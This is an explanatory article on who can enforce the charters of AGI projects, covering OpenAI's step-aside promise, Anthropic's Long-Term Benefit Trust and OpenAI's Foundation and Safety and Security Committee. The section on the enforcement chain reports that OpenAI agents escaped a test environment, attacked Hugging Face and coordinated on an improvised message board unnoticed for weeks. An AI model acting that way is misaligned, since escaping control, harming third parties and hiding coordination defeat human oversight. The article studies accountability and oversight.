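# Outside guardians with the right to enforce an AGI project's charter

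## What an outside guardian of an AGI project's charter does

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and governments may try too, alone or in groups. An AGI project is any organisation that builds AGI, whether a company, a national programme or a body set up by several states.

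An AGI project can bind itself with a charter, a set of founding rules that state its purpose and limit what its leaders may do. These rules need someone to enforce them, and a guardian is a person or body outside the project's management with the right to do so. Some guardians, such as trustees, hold office for that purpose. Others, such as shareholders or foreign governments, have their own interests and will enforce the charter when it suits them.

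### Company, statute, treaty

A company's charter is its certificate of incorporation, the document its founders file with a state to create it. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the public benefit stated in its certificate (Frazier, *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, 2025). Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (*2026 Public Benefit Report*).

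A project set up as a company has the widest choice of guardians. Shareholders can sue, and outsiders can have the power to choose directors, as trustees do at Anthropic and a nonprofit does at OpenAI. If charitable assets are involved, the state's attorney general, its chief law officer, can also intervene.

A government that ran its own AGI programme would normally set it up by statute, within constitutional limits. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, in which Congress gave nuclear weapons work to a civilian commission and required the commission to keep a joint committee of Congress informed. Such a programme has no shareholders or donors, so the remaining guardians are legislators, who control the budget, and courts that can declare an official act unlawful.

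Several states that built AGI together would write their charter as a treaty, much as twelve European states did in 1953 for the physics laboratory CERN. The states themselves would then be the guardians. A citizen or charity in one of them would usually have no right to complain under the treaty and would have to persuade a government to complain instead.

An attorney general's power over an AGI project depends heavily on the project's legal form. In a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) cites a state statute that makes the office responsible for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring compliance with articles of incorporation and protecting charitable assets. This power extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. Because OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, based in California and incorporated in Delaware,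 both states had authority over it when it wanted to restructure. According to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, OpenAI's original proposal would have left the nonprofit in control of nothing, and the attorneys general would then have had no power under charity law to oversee the business.

A state attorney general would have almost no basis for enforcing the charter of a federal AGI programme. The programme would have no state certificate of incorporation and no charitable assets, and the constitutional doctrine of intergovernmental immunity bars a state from regulating the federal government's own operations. A state can still sue the federal government, but it must show an injury of its own and identify a law in which Congress has allowed the suit.

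Frazier doubts that states have the capacity to oversee AI companies and proposes that Congress create a federal charter for frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models. A better-funded federal supervisor could then replace state officials. The drawback is that enforcement would depend on a single guardian, within a government that is also a customer of the laboratories.

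### Why insiders make weak enforcers

Every large project has people inside it whose job is to keep it to the rules, such as a compliance officer or a safety team. They know more than any outsider does, and they know it sooner. But their position is weak when the rules restrain management, because management would have to enforce those rules against itself and can often rewrite them.

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which the company wrote for itself, contained a pledge to halt or withhold models if it could not guarantee proper safety measures in advance. In 2026 the company pulled back from the pledge, citing pressure from competitors and a lack of faith in unilateral pledges, as Murgia recounts in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* This reasoning has some merit, because a company that stops alone loses ground to rivals that carry on, and the public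 may gain little from its sacrifice. But Anthropic could act on it because the company had the power to amend its own pledge.

Formally separating overseers from managers helps only if different people fill the posts. At OpenAI, a nonprofit controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics, all but two of the nonprofit's 11 board members also sit on the company's board.

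Insiders sometimes act against their commercial interest. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This is evidence that self-restraint is possible, but weaker evidence that it will last, since the company could also have chosen to continue.

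Before OpenAI restructured, *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*, in Tech Policy Press, called for enforcement by someone truly independent, with the resources and incentives to protect the public interest. A single guardian may not have all of these qualities. An attorney general is independent of the company but may have no engineers, while a large shareholder can pay for experts but may not want to slow the company down.

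### Complainant, judge and enforcer

People use "enforce" for three different jobs. A complainant alleges a breach. A judge, in a court or on an arbitration panel, decides whether it occurred and what should follow. An enforcer makes the loser comply, for instance by seizing money or putting someone else in charge.

Most guardians can only bring complaints for others to decide. Under OpenAI's memorandum with California, for example, an attorney general who believes the company has broken the agreement cannot order it to comply, and must instead persuade a judge of the Superior Court in San Francisco. A few guardians can decide a matter themselves. A nonprofit with the power to remove a company's directors can do so without a court's permission, but it must go to court if the directors refuse to leave.

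| Form of charter | Who may complain | Who decides | Who compels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Shareholders, a controlling nonprofit, trustees, an attorney general | A state court | The same court, through fines, contempt orders or the removal of directors |
| Statute or constitution | Citizens and firms that the breach harms; in some countries, legislators | An ordinary or constitutional court | Officers of the executive, the branch that runs the project |
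| Treaty | The states that are parties | An international court or arbitration panel, if the parties have accepted one | Other states, through sanctions or the withdrawal of benefits |

The enforcer of a statute is hard to classify as an outside guardian. In the United States, the marshals who carry out federal court orders belong to the Department of Justice, which is part of the same executive branch that would run a national AGI programme.

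Standing is the legal right to bring a particular complaint to a court or tribunal. A person can be right about a breach, and even be harmed by it, and still lack standing. Not For Private Gain observes that if an ordinary public benefit corporation without a controlling nonprofit grossly disregarded its mission, only its shareholders would have recourse. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but being one of its intended beneficiaries does not by itself give a person standing.

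### The enforcement chain

To get a breach of the charter remedied, the guardian must notice the breach, have standing to challenge it, win a decision in time, obtain an effective order and make sure the order is obeyed.

Problems can be hard to notice, even for the project itself. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts in a later review that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were behind the attack, and that by then Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. The agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May. Whether or not any of this broke the charter, it shows that a right to receive reports is limited, because a project cannot report what it has not yet noticed.

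A complaint can fail before anyone looks at the facts because the plaintiff lacks standing or filed too late. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it for $150 billion, accusing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying the nonprofit mission to enrich themselves. A federal jury ruled against him in 2026 because he had filed too late, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to end deal with SpaceX-owned Cursor, deepening Musk-Altman clash* (2026). Courts are also slow. Musk's federal case began in 2024 and was still at trial in May 2026, and a project can train and release several generations of models in that time.

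Even a timely ruling may not repair the harm. Damages cannot recover a model that outsiders have already copied. A judge can readily forbid a single act, such as a sale of assets, but will struggle to order years of careful research and check that it happened. The losing party may also disobey. Fines and contempt orders work on a company that needs bank accounts and staff. They work less well on a government, and a state that has decided to leave a treaty may ignore a tribunal altogether.

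The steps multiply. Write *p*₁ for the chance that the guardian notices the breach, and *p*₂ to *p*₅ for the chance that each later step holds, given that all the earlier ones did. The chance of a cure is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If every step holds 80% of the time, then *P* = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so the guardian succeeds about one time in three. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the numbers here are only illustrative. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having held, so the calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the guardian would need each step to hold about 96% of the time.

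One very weak step lowers the chance of a cure far more than moderate weakness in every step. If the guardian notices only one breach in five and each of the other four steps still succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of a cure falls to 8%. Perfecting those four steps would raise it only to 20%. Spending on better lawyers therefore achieves little if the guardian cannot see what the project is doing.

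Adding guardians helps only to the extent that they can fail independently. Suppose two guardians rely on the same disclosures, so they both notice a breach one time in five and otherwise both miss it. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance the project would obey either guardian and a 20% chance it would obey neither. If their other steps are independent, the second guardian raises the chance of a cure from 8% to about 12%. Adding more guardians like these cannot raise it above 16%, the chance that they notice the breach times the chance that the project obeys.

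A guardian that is unlikely to succeed may still be useful, because fear of a penalty may deter a project from breaching its charter. If the project's leaders weigh only gains and losses, they will refrain from a breach when the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it exceeds the gain. If that chance is one in three, the penalty must be about three times the gain, and if it is 8%, about twelve times. Such a penalty is conceivable for an improper sale of assets, but much less so when the gain is a commanding lead in AGI.

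### When the project pulls ahead

A capability gap is a lead in AI capability so large that outsiders can no longer match or fully assess what the project can do. The most extreme gap is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for a project to achieve complete domination of the world, even if states opposed it.

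A capability gap between the project and outsiders threatens both a guardian's information and its leverage. A guardian that cannot build or test comparable systems has to rely on the project's account of what those systems do. Its leverage is whatever it can impose on or withhold from a disobedient project. A project with far better systems needs outsiders' money, labour and goodwill less, so it loses less by defying them.

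A gap lowers the odds of two steps in the chain, noticing a breach and securing obedience, which are the steps that extra guardians are most likely to have in common. The information problem may start inside the project. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI warned in a November 2026 essay that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the aims its makers intended, may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. The company wanted the test for passing a first capability threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. If the developers cannot follow what a system is doing, a guardian with the right to question them will learn little.

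### Who could enforce OpenAI's promise to step aside?

In 2018 OpenAI published a statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter. In it, OpenAI wrote that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." Case-by-case agreements would set the details, and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

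OpenAI's Charter is not its certificate of incorporation, despite the name, and its legal force has varied. Before the restructuring, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company put the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to preserve that duty and pointed out that OpenAI had created it by contract.

The agreements that California and Delaware secured in October 2025 give the promise a weaker basis. Under California's memorandum, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, described in the same paragraph as the principles the PBC will use to execute its mission. Delaware's commitment, as Delaware News (2025) summarises it, is somewhat firmer because the PBC is to use those principles. Not For Private Gain welcomed this as an important concession, but added that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were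 in the certificate of incorporation, which it was not.

OpenAI has since made its intentions less clear. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) published a new list of principles that omits the promise. He said only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that the company would no longer step aside. Yet the old Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, and Not For Private Gain was asking the company to confirm that it remained committed and to describe its preparations.

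Suppose a careful rival came close to building AGI. The rival is a party to neither agreement and would have trouble showing that a published statement of principles gave it any rights. Shareholders may have standing to sue over the directors' duties, but they would be asking the company to abandon a race in which they have invested. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who refused to stop competing, but most of its board members are also directors of the company. That leaves the attorneys general, who supervise the nonprofit and can go to court over the agreements.

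Outside guardians would have a hard case. They would need to know how near OpenAI and its competitor were to AGI, which both companies would have reasons to conceal. They would also have to convince a judge that "value-aligned" has a definite meaning, and that the triggering condition, which the charter says only "might be" typical, had occurred. If the two-year forecast were right, a lawsuit as long as Musk's would use up most of the time available. A court could perhaps order OpenAI to halt a particular project, but it could hardly make OpenAI's engineers give a competitor their best ideas.

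OpenAI would also have an argument from antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors to hold back. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines limits on output and the division of markets among the legal risks of cooperation on safety, and warns that the possibility of a case may be enough to deter laboratories. Four consumers have now sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The allegation is unproven, and one company stepping aside on its own differs from several agreeing to slow down. But the promise also involves assisting the rival under an agreement with it, so OpenAI's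 lawyers could tell a court that keeping the promise would expose the company to liability.

The attorneys general would probably do better to make the more modest claim that the nonprofit's directors, who owe their duties to the mission, failed to seriously consider the promise when the moment came. A judge could rule on that without deciding which company was closer to AGI. The remedy would probably be modest too, perhaps an order to reconsider, and both companies would keep training their models in the meantime.

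## Trustees who appoint Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's main outside guardian is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who choose most of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and do not help run it. Their authority comes from a purpose trust, an unusual legal arrangement.

### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, someone hands property to trustees, who must manage it for named beneficiaries, such as the donor's children. If the trustees steal or squander the property, the children can sue them.

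A purpose trust serves an aim, such as the upkeep of a grave, rather than a person, so it has no beneficiary who could sue. English courts refused to recognise most such trusts for this reason. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), the judge reasoned that every trust must have somebody in whose favour a court can order the trustees to perform. Charitable trusts were the main exception, because the attorney general could sue on the public's behalf.

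Delaware now permits purpose trusts by statute and lets the person creating one specify in its founding document who may enforce it. If nobody had that right, trustees could neglect the trust's purpose, or even work against it, without facing a legal challenge.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust's purpose mirrors the company's. The trustees, like the directors, must therefore see that Anthropic balances profit against its mission. A trust that must also consider profit would struggle to qualify as a charity, so an attorney general probably has no power to supervise it as one.

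### Five trustees and a special share

Directors normally answer only to stockholders, who can elect, remove and sue them. As Anthropic explained when it announced the trust in 2023, becoming a public benefit corporation allowed its directors to weigh the public interest but gave the public no power over them. The company therefore made the trust a new kind of stockholder, one with no money at stake. It issued a special class of stock, Class T, that only the trust may hold and that carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors.

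The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Under the certificate of incorporation, the last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The board therefore had some say over how soon the trust could elect a majority. Anthropic said it started slowly because it wanted room to correct an experimental design and because a young company often works best with few parties to consult.

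Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah, who chaired the trust and ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend

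Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. Before doing so, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, but they need not follow the advice. Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). He added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

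### Founders' votes and trustees' votes

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026, and trading began on 19 November. The board now has seven seats. The trust appoints and removes the directors in four of them, and the founders control the election of the other three.

International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* both describe five classes of stock.

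| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also hold some | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | None |
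| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of issues | None |

Class F consists of a single share. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic can issue as much Class A stock as it likes without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the general vote. The trust holds no percentage of that vote. Its power is separate, and the founders' majority does not let them choose the directors the trust appoints.

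Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven can direct it, or two if only three remained. If the founders deadlock, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. The founders together also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some stock options, so their combined voting power is somewhat higher than 50.1%.

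The founders' control can end. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. This process takes at least 540 days, or about a year and a half, from the day their number there falls below three.

After that the trust would have the most power in the company, because it would still elect most of the board and no single bloc would automatically win the general vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would also serve staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against takeovers. But the founders may stay for decades. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, expects the sunset to come well after the date by which Anthropic expects the singularity, the point at which humans can no longer predict or control AI progress. If he is right,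 the trust will be at its weakest during the years when a guardian matters most.

The trust's power has also weakened a more conventional safeguard, an independent committee to nominate directors. Because a single holder elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and is exempt from having one. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on its nominating committee.

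### When others can overrule the trust

The 2023 rules allowed three ways to materially amend Anthropic's trust or its powers. The trustees could agree to an amendment with the stockholders. They could also agree to one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. This limit was presumably there because the trustees would then be bargaining with their own appointees. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also impose an amendment without the trustees' consent.

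The supermajority required to undo the trust was to rise as the trust's power grew. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts it at 75% of voting power before November 2025, not counting non-voting preferred stock or the trust's own shares. An AI model that checked the entry also found a second route, which required majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. The source is too weak to settle the exact figure, but if the second route existed, the 75% threshold alone would overstate how hard the trust was to undo.

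On either route, the founders would have needed the support of investors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that under the 2026 structure, the founders can instead overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

So the founders cannot overrule the trust alone, and Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties. How much this protects the trust depends on how large a share of the employee vote the founders need and whether employees would vote against their own bosses.

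One of the four Class T seats also has special rules, and Mowshowitz calls it "trickier" than the rest. This matters because the trust's majority is only one seat. If the trustees cannot freely choose or remove the director who holds it, they fully control only three of the seven seats, and the other four directors can outvote their appointees.

### A safeguard or an escape

Anthropic defended the original override by saying that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely get something like this right the first time. It wanted a "failsafe" in case the design went wrong, and it raised the threshold over time because it expected experience to accumulate and the stakes to grow. Morley and colleagues add that the override protects stockholders against the trustees.

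The trustees choose their own successors, so a group that became reckless or incompetent could stay in charge for years. In a paper covered by Fortune (2026), Fried argues from OpenAI's history that guardians can harm both investors and the mission they are there to protect. If that can happen, it would be rash to give five people a power that nobody could take back.

Critics object that those the trust is meant to restrain should not be able to remove it. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman observed that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. He argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

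He was writing about the earlier rule, but his objection is stronger against an override that founders and employees control. Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the chief executive, because he wanted to release a dangerous model. Amodei would have one of the seven votes in Founder LLC, and his co-founders and employees might well side with him. Under the earlier rule, he would also have had to persuade outside investors.

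Investors are not obviously better judges of safety. They would probably have used the override to protect their returns, whereas Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Founders and employees may care more about the mission than investors do. But people who sincerely care about a mission can still be wrong about whether their own product is safe, and the trust exists partly for that case.

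The timing of an override matters as much as who holds it, because a process that takes a year can correct a bad design, but one that takes a week can also defeat the trustees in the middle of a dispute. Delaware law normally requires the board to approve a change to the certificate before stockholders vote on it. If that rule applied here, directors loyal to the trust could stop the proposal from reaching a vote. The drafters may have provided a way around this, since an override that the trust's own directors could block would be a weak failsafe.

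### Who can sue the trustees

The trust agreement entitles two kinds of enforcer to sue the trustees: Anthropic itself, and any group of stockholders that has held a large enough percentage of the company's equity for long enough. Investors who bought shares in November may be able to sue the directors in some circumstances, but they would need a qualifying holding to sue the trustees.

The company can sue its own guardian, which is apparently normal under Delaware law. This power should matter only if the trustees break the trust's rules. A court would not overturn a director's appointment merely because management disliked it.

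The enforcers' incentives are lopsided, however. Anthropic would have every reason to sue trustees who interfered too much, but its management would hardly sue them for standing by while it took reckless risks. A large stockholder that cared about the mission might, but members of the public have no right to sue.

Outsiders would struggle to judge whether the trustees had broken the rules, because most of the rules are not public. Anyone can read the certificate of incorporation, the summaries by Anthropic and its lawyers, and now the prospectus, but not the trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, noted four days before the prospectus appeared that Anthropic had not disclosed the provisions governing the trust. Critics have asked the company to publish the agreement, or at least to let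 an independent reader examine it and report any serious concerns.

### What the trustees can find out

The trustees' contract with Anthropic gives them a broad right to request information and resources, as long as the requests are reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding expense or effort that would be clearly unreasonable and far greater than any benefit to the trust.

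These exceptions look sensible, and few outside guardians have such a broad right. The weakness is that the trustees must know what to ask for. If a safety team found something alarming in a new model and management kept quiet, the trustees would have no reason to ask about it. They could routinely request every safety report, but Anthropic's staff would still write the reports.

Anthropic must also give the trust advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Provisions of this kind usually cover events such as mergers, and it is unclear whether the release of a dangerous model would qualify. Anthropic and its lawyers mention only notice, although Bilanz says the trust can block important decisions. Notice gives the trustees time to object, but if management goes ahead anyway, the trustees' remedy is to change the board.

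### How fast the trustees can act

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy and cannot dismiss the chief executive. To stop a release, they would have to learn of the danger, conclude that the directors were not dealing with it, remove some of them and find replacements. The new board would then have to vote to halt the release or dismiss the chief executive.

The new directors would have the same legal duties as the directors they replaced, and would not be the trustees' delegates. A newly appointed director could still decide that the release should go ahead, and the trustees could respond only by replacing that director too.

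The prospectus also leaves some doubt about who makes the final decision to release a model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions. A board that can fire the chief executive can presumably get its way eventually, but the trustees may not have time to wait if the dispute is over a model that is ready to ship. A clear rule would settle such a dispute faster.

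The power to remove directors can work without being used, because directors who know that the trustees can replace them have a reason to ask management hard questions early. This makes the trust better suited to slow problems than to emergencies. Anthropic set up the trust with slow problems in mind. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. Its examples of their work were ensuring that leaders had incentives to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from theft by foreign governments.

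Even a board that acts quickly may not prevail. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and pressure from employees and investors brought him back four days later. At Anthropic, the founders and employees would also have votes.

### How the trust has used its power

The trust has used its powers slowly. In 2021, Anthropic originally planned for an earlier version of the trust to elect a director in 2023. The first director Anthropic announced as the trust's appointee was Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent and joined the board in 2024. Luke Muehlhauser, a director who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, stepped down at the same time. Stein-Perlman suspected that the appointment was late and guessed that the trust would fill Muehlhauser's seat next. The trust next appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, about a year after Kreps.

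One defence of these delays is that each milestone gave the trust a right to appoint a director but no deadline. Taking a few months to find the right person is also reasonable, since a poor director could do lasting damage. But by the end of 2024 Anthropic had raised more than twice the $6 billion that could trigger the last stage, and the trust did not have a board majority until 2026. An empty seat also gives the trust no vote on what the board decides in the meantime.

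In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic said that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, tried to work out which four of the seven directors the company had counted. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan were clearly among them. He first took the fourth to be Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had joined in February, but later thought Daniela Amodei was more likely. If so, the trust's first majority depended on an executive of the company it oversees. That might also explain why one Class T seat has special rules, though nothing confirms that Amodei holds that seat.

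The majority lasted just over five weeks. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, which left six directors, and by Kingston's count the trust had elected three of them. Because a tied motion fails, those three could have blocked a decision by voting together, but they would have needed another director's support to dismiss the chief executive.

The trust has also been slow to fill its own vacancies. Matheny and Christiano, the two original trustees with the most expertise in AI safety, had both left by the spring of 2024. (Christiano has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent.) By mid-2026 Kingston counted three trustees: Shah, the foreign policy specialist Richard Fontaine and the former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Anthropic had also announced the appointment of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, but he was not on Kingston's list. If three trustees decide by majority,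 two of them can choose most of the board of a company with an expected market value of $1.5 trillion.

Kingston thought these trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but were weaker on the risk of people losing control of AI, though Bernanke has endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that risk. After the prospectus came out, Mowshowitz similarly wrote that the trust looked like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

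Governance experience would help the trustees catch a conflict of interest or a chief executive who misled the board. It would help them less in judging a technical report's conclusion that a new model is safe. They would need someone to tell them whether the tests were sound, and many of the people best placed to do so work for Anthropic. The company has agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who could give the trustees a second opinion if allowed to report to them directly.

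## The nonprofit that controls OpenAI

OpenAI's guardian is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a special class of stock in the company, much as Anthropic's trust does. On paper, the Foundation has more power than the trust. It appoints the company's whole board, whereas the trust elects four of seven directors. One of the Foundation's committees can also halt the release of a model. Unlike the trust, the Foundation has a great deal of money at stake.

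The Foundation is the original nonprofit, founded in 2015. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, then worth about $130 billion. By December 2026 it was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

### What the Class N shares do

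The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares and does not depend on how much ordinary stock it owns. While it holds the Class N shares, its board alone can appoint the company's directors. The board can also vote to remove them without calling a shareholders' meeting.

Shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain found in the certificate of incorporation that this takes a two-thirds vote, and that shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could remove directors they thought too devoted to the mission but could not install their own.

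The Foundation holds 26% of the shares, so if every share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their combined votes to reach two-thirds of the total. That figure falls as the company issues new stock. Not For Private Gain calculated that a funding round in March 2026 may have cut the Foundation's stake to 22.3%, which would lower the figure to about 86%. A public offering would lower it further.

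Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the mission in its certificate of incorporation
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other stock that can vote on directors, apart from certain issues of Class B shares
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

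These approvals protect the Foundation's position more than they guide the company's work. None of them covers what the company trains, whom it sells to or how it lobbies. The nonprofit once had a much larger role. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialise AGI at all. Not For Private Gain called the loss of that right "poignant".

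The memorandum also leaves the Foundation's board free to give up control by relinquishing the Class N shares. Pressure to do so could come with the public offering, because investors often dislike a shareholder who can replace the whole board. OpenAI now plans the offering for 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive the offering.

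### When directors must ignore profit

An ordinary PBC's board decides how much weight to give shareholders and the public, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* points out. OpenAI's certificate removes that discretion on safety and security issues, where directors must consider only the mission and may not consider stockholders' financial interests.

This gives a director who votes to delay a lucrative model a good legal defense against angry investors. It also means a director would breach the certificate by voting to release an unsafe model because the company needs the revenue.

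The rule covers only safety and security issues, and OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as one. The rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, though lobbying against a safety law could affect the public's safety more than many decisions about individual models. If the directors classify a decision as commercial, they can still weigh the mission against profit.

A breach would also be hard to prove, because the mission is so broad. A director may sincerely believe that a quick release benefits humanity, perhaps because a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead, but one who mainly cares about revenue can give the same reason.

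The Foundation's wealth makes the line even harder to draw. If the company's value rises, the Foundation has more to spend on curing diseases, which also serves the mission. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would make the Foundation favour speed when the public needed caution.

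### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and deploys its models. The committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even when the release meets the risk thresholds that the company wrote for itself.

OpenAI also agreed in the memorandum that a contract between the Foundation and the company would give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can therefore stop a release directly, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do.

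The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He is allowed to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about AI safety. He doesn't need to know what to ask for as much as Anthropic's trustees do, but he may still miss anything management keeps from the board.

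Halting a release does nothing about dangers that arise earlier. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing. The committee's remit includes development, so it could presumably order the company to stop a training run, but the memorandum specifically mentions only releases. The contract might settle the question, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

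The committee could have plenty of help if the Foundation asked for it. The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what this requires, the Foundation's board decides, which is a power few guardians have.

### Two delayed models

The best evidence of how the committee works comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

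This shows that the committee does more than approve whatever management sends it. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for what the company would readily agree to. A harder test would be an order to withhold a flagship model for months while a competitor released its own.

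The committee has the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, as Сизов reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

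The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. Its website lists three initial programmes, including life sciences and AI resilience.

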